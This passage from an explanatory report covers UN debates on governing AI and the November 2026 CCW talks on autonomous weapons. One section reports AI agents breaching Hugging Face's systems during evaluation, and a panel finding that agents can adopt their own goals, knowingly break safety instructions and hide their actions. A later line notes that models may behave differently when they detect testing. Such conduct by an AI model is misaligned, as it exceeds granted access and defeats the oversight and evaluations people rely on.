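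*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the participants' statements to find common ground. It finds none on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the main bloc of developing countries did not mention human rights. The countries also said little about where states should deal with AI as a risk to peace or security. The scholars thought countries were most likely to make real commitments on wider access to the technology, a theme throughout the meeting.

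Guterres already had plans for that. More than twenty states had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network, and he was about to send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. Both were on the advisers' 2024 list. Neither had yet given a poor country much computing power, and the fund would depend on donors.

Guterres was more ambitious about safety. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks". An agency might do that work, but he did not propose one or say who else would do it. He also asked companies directly to test products for child safety under independent oversight and to publish the carbon, water and land footprints of their systems. A Secretary-General can launch a voluntary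 pledge without waiting for 193 governments to agree, but companies can ignore it.

### The panel reaches the Council's subject

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred in a real system.

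The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying lesson was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

It suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Security Council's responsibility. The advisers had said in 2024 that more serious risks might justify a stronger institution, and the incident is at least some evidence that one is justified. The panel left that conclusion to governments.

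### Does the IAEA model fit?

IAEA inspectors track a scarce physical material, but AI tools leave very little trace, as Guterres told the Council in 2023. Anyone can copy a finished model as a computer file. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can take them back.

Supporters of the comparison reply that inspectors could count the hardware. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, and few companies can make the chips. The panel found that a single firm had at least 80% of the world market at each of three steps: ASML in lithography machines, TSMC in making the most advanced chips and NVIDIA in designing chips for AI. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. The panel gave these figures as evidence that power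 was concentrated, not as an argument for inspections, but they suggest that inspectors would have a manageable number of factories and data centres to watch.

Counting chips would still not show what they were being used for. The same data centre can train a model to translate medical records or to find weaknesses in a power grid. Bengio told the Council in September 2025 that countries may not trust one another, so any agreement on AI has to be verifiable, and that this requires new technology, "just like we did for nuclear". He said researchers were working on both software and hardware for this, and he referred members to a brief on verification by the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, according to the United Nations transcript. The tools he described still needed technical advances, so an agency founded that year would have had to start without them.

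Testing AI models is a weaker substitute for the kind of inspection used on uranium if the models can tell when they are being tested, because they could then behave differently.

The comparison therefore works best for the hardware used to train the largest models and worst for models already in circulation. Even for hardware, the politics of inspection differ. The IAEA's compulsory inspections fall mainly on countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the leading powers, because they hold most of the hardware. The United States has rejected global governance of AI outright. China supports a central role for the UN, but letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would be a much bigger commitment.

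Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, who was also running to succeed Guterres, was sceptical too. He told RIA Novosti in July (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026) that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to take in everything happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put it all in one bag and pretend to manage it. The Russian state agency's headline presented him as opposing global control of AI, but he did want some common criteria, and to work with the leading companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Russia's nuclear corporation Rosatom.

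In November 2026, in his last weeks in office, Guterres again made a firmer request. He called on countries to develop an inclusive global framework for managing the risks of AI within a year, and warned that humanity needed international oversight to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The deadline falls almost eleven months after his term ends. The dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, with the panel's first full annual report to consider and a new Secretary-General in office.

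## The call for a ban on autonomous weapons by 2026

In a message to government experts in Geneva in March 2019, Guterres called machines that could take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", and said international law should prohibit them. In July 2023 he added a deadline of 2026 for the ban on autonomous weapons.

The experts were meeting under the CCW, which dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a framework to which the parties add protocols, each with rules for one kind of weapon. They have agreed on five, the last in 2003. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them, and supporters of a new treaty often cite it. The parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

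The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. None of the principles prohibits any weapon. In 2021 the group could not agree on a report, as Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* records.

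In October 2023 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 with specific prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons. Guterres repeated the deadline in a 2024 report (A/79/88) on states' views, which the General Assembly had asked him to collect.

### What the wording would ban

In July 2023 Guterres described the treaty to the Council as a ban on weapons that work "without human control or oversight" and cannot be used lawfully under humanitarian law, according to the UN Security Council record. In December 2024 he asked for "prohibitions and restrictions". In September 2025 he asked for a ban on systems operating without human control and dropped the condition about humanitarian law.

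The "and" in the 2023 version could change which weapons the treaty bans. If a weapon must both lack human control and be impossible to use lawfully, the ban covers only weapons that armies may not use anyway. It could still stop states from making or selling them, but it would add little to the rules for the battlefield. If the words after "and" merely describe what Guterres believed about all weapons without human control, the ban covers all of those weapons.

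Many warships carry defence systems that detect incoming missiles and shoot them down while an officer watches and can switch the system off. These systems have human oversight, and navies can easily use them lawfully against missiles at sea, so the 2023 wording allows them on either reading. The 2025 wording is less clear because it does not mention oversight, and the officer does not choose each target and has only seconds to intervene. If "human control" means approving every shot, the treaty would ban systems that navies have relied on for decades.

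A drone that targets people is a harder case. Suppose an army sends one over part of the front to attack anyone whose shape, heat and movement match a stored profile, without anyone approving each attack. The 2025 wording would ban it. But if the 2023 wording requires both conditions, the army can argue that the drone is lawful in an area where it expects only enemy soldiers. The law also protects wounded or surrendering soldiers, and a sensor profile may not distinguish them from those still fighting.

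Many governments want to address such differences with a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people. It would allow others within limits, for example on where they operate, for how long and against what. The ship's system could stay in service under such rules, but the drone would be illegal. Guterres's 2024 wording fits this approach best. In his New Agenda for Peace, he had also asked states to regulate all other autonomous weapons, but he left this out when he described the proposal to the Council.

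### The arguments over a treaty

Humanitarian law requires a commander to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. It does not specify how long before an attack a person may make that judgement, or how much they must know about the target. Someone who launches a drone in the morning cannot know who will be on a road in the afternoon. Supporters of a treaty want it to define how much of the decision a machine may make.

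They also worry about accountability. If faulty software kills a family, the commander may not have foreseen it and the programmer did not intend it, so a prosecutor may struggle to convict anyone of a war crime. Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving military technology.

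The United States argued against new legal limits in a working paper on 4 November 2026, summarised in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. It said that nobody had shown a need for such limits, and that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding document, which governments could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology and tactics changed.

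Some autonomous functions may well protect civilians, such as a missile's ability to recognise a bus and abort its attack. A two-tier treaty could allow such a missile, so the example does not count against binding rules. The argument about speed is stronger, since treaties take years to enter into force and are hard to amend, though a government can drop voluntary guidelines as quickly as it adopts them.

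Russia has told other governments that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that it opposes a binding instrument. Israel also considers existing law adequate and has argued that autonomy can help armed forces comply with it. India has called a binding instrument premature and wants the talks to stay in the CCW.

China has supported a ban in principle, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it listed five features: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its operation, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and its learning takes it beyond what people expect. The drone in the example would fall outside the ban if its operator could recall it. China could accept such a treaty without giving up much, since few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off.

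Opponents also say that the terms are too unsettled for a treaty. The expert group partly answered this in September 2026 with a working description of the weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. The description excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. It gives negotiators a starting point, though it is not a legal definition. They have made less progress on deciding how much human control is enough.

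The hardest objection is that important states might not join. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons with no human involvement, but it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones. It also considered the participation of technologically advanced countries essential. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so if Japan joined and China, Russia and North Korea did not, Japan would have accepted limits that its neighbours had not.

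Verification is also difficult, because an inspector examining a drone may not be able to tell whether it needs a person's approval to fire, and a software update could quickly remove that requirement.

### Votes in New York, drafts in Geneva

The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes roughly indicate how many states want to proceed. Its First Committee backed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025.

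On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Its author, Magnus Løvold, writes for Spoiler Alert, a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. China abstained. India, which had voted against the 2023 resolution, was not among the opponents.

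A government could vote for the resolution and still oppose new law, including Guterres's treaty, because an "instrument" can be non-binding.

In Geneva, the experts had a more limited task. In 2023 the CCW's parties had asked them to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a document called the rolling text and revised it between sessions. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

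The annual meeting of the CCW's parties in November 2025 did little to speed up the process. It lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, from the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will. The parties did set dates for the group's last two sessions and for the Review Conference, a larger meeting held every five years, where they would decide what to do next.

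On 4 September 2026, the last day of its three-year mandate, the group adopted its report by consensus. American and Russian opposition had made diplomats doubt that the group would agree on anything, as Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). Løvold considers the final report heavily watered down.

The experts said that states should use autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and should limit the scale, duration and area of an operation and the types of target. States should also be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible. The experts wanted precautions against biased data and against operators trusting a machine too much, and agreed that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

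These measures are much of what a treaty's second tier would contain, but the first tier is missing. The ICRC pointed out that the group had not agreed on specific prohibitions or restrictions and had mostly restated general principles. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but is not in the final text.

### The Review Conference, November 2026

Governments made three main proposals for the next mandate. Seven countries wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year, and Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested two years. The United States proposed a five-year mandate to write a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. The table compares these proposals with the mandate that the conference adopted.

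| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

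Guterres's allies pressed for a treaty in the days before the conference. On 13 November his human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked states to "urgently agree on binding international rules", according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). Spoljaric said the same day that every state had a responsibility not to leave the future of war to machines.

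The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute was about the right of observers, including the European Union, to speak. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they still discussed the mandate, partly in private.

By midweek, campaigners had counted 98 countries in favour of a binding treaty (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A clear majority had also backed Schialer's proposal, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the most detailed account of the final days. By Thursday evening, however, all the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed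 on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol".

On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Løvold writes that hardly anyone knew what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols. During the night the proposal changed to an ordinary protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then that presumption was removed.

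At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft on the screen contained a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The majority had by then given up its demand that the result be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates in the corridors said its negotiators had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Both phrases were gone by 3.30 a.m., and the conference ended just before 5 a.m. with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

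Like Russia, the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to the Swissinfo report that Ziegler reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The final document does not name the countries that objected or give their reasons.

日本時事新聞 reports that, under that document, the experts will consider how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, what would help states carry it out, and whether that law needs to be codified and developed. Their 2028 report will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must agree on the report by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block that recommendation. Even if neither does, the report will come about two years after Guterres's deadline.

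The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The experts have a bigger task than before, since they will now write the instrument itself and not just its elements. But the ICRC's judgement seems more accurate, because the parties left open the question that had divided them for years. A mandate to "negotiate" would have sent a stronger signal and made a protocol the expected result, though any party could still have blocked the protocol because adopting it would have required consensus.

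### Routes outside the CCW

Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. They could start in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a vote within days. Under a 2024 resolution, the Assembly has already held consultations in New York on autonomous weapons, open to countries outside the CCW. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* is In den Bosch's briefing to the participants on his group's work.

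A group of willing governments could also negotiate on its own. When CCW talks produced only partial limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited other countries to write a complete ban, and they signed it in December 1997. After CCW members failed in 2006 to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, Norway started a similar process that led to a treaty ready for signature in 2008.

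The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters argue that such bans make a weapon less acceptable even to countries that do not sign. But campaigners against landmines could point to thousands of people maimed each year by a recognisable object, and governments could count the mines they destroyed. Autonomy is harder to see and count because an army can add it to drones it already owns.

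The bans on cluster munitions and landmines have also weakened. A 2026 working paper for the Convention on Cluster Munitions reports that countries are joining more slowly, one member has withdrawn and the weapons are still being used. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. They may be just as reluctant to accept limits on autonomous weapons when Russia rejects those limits.
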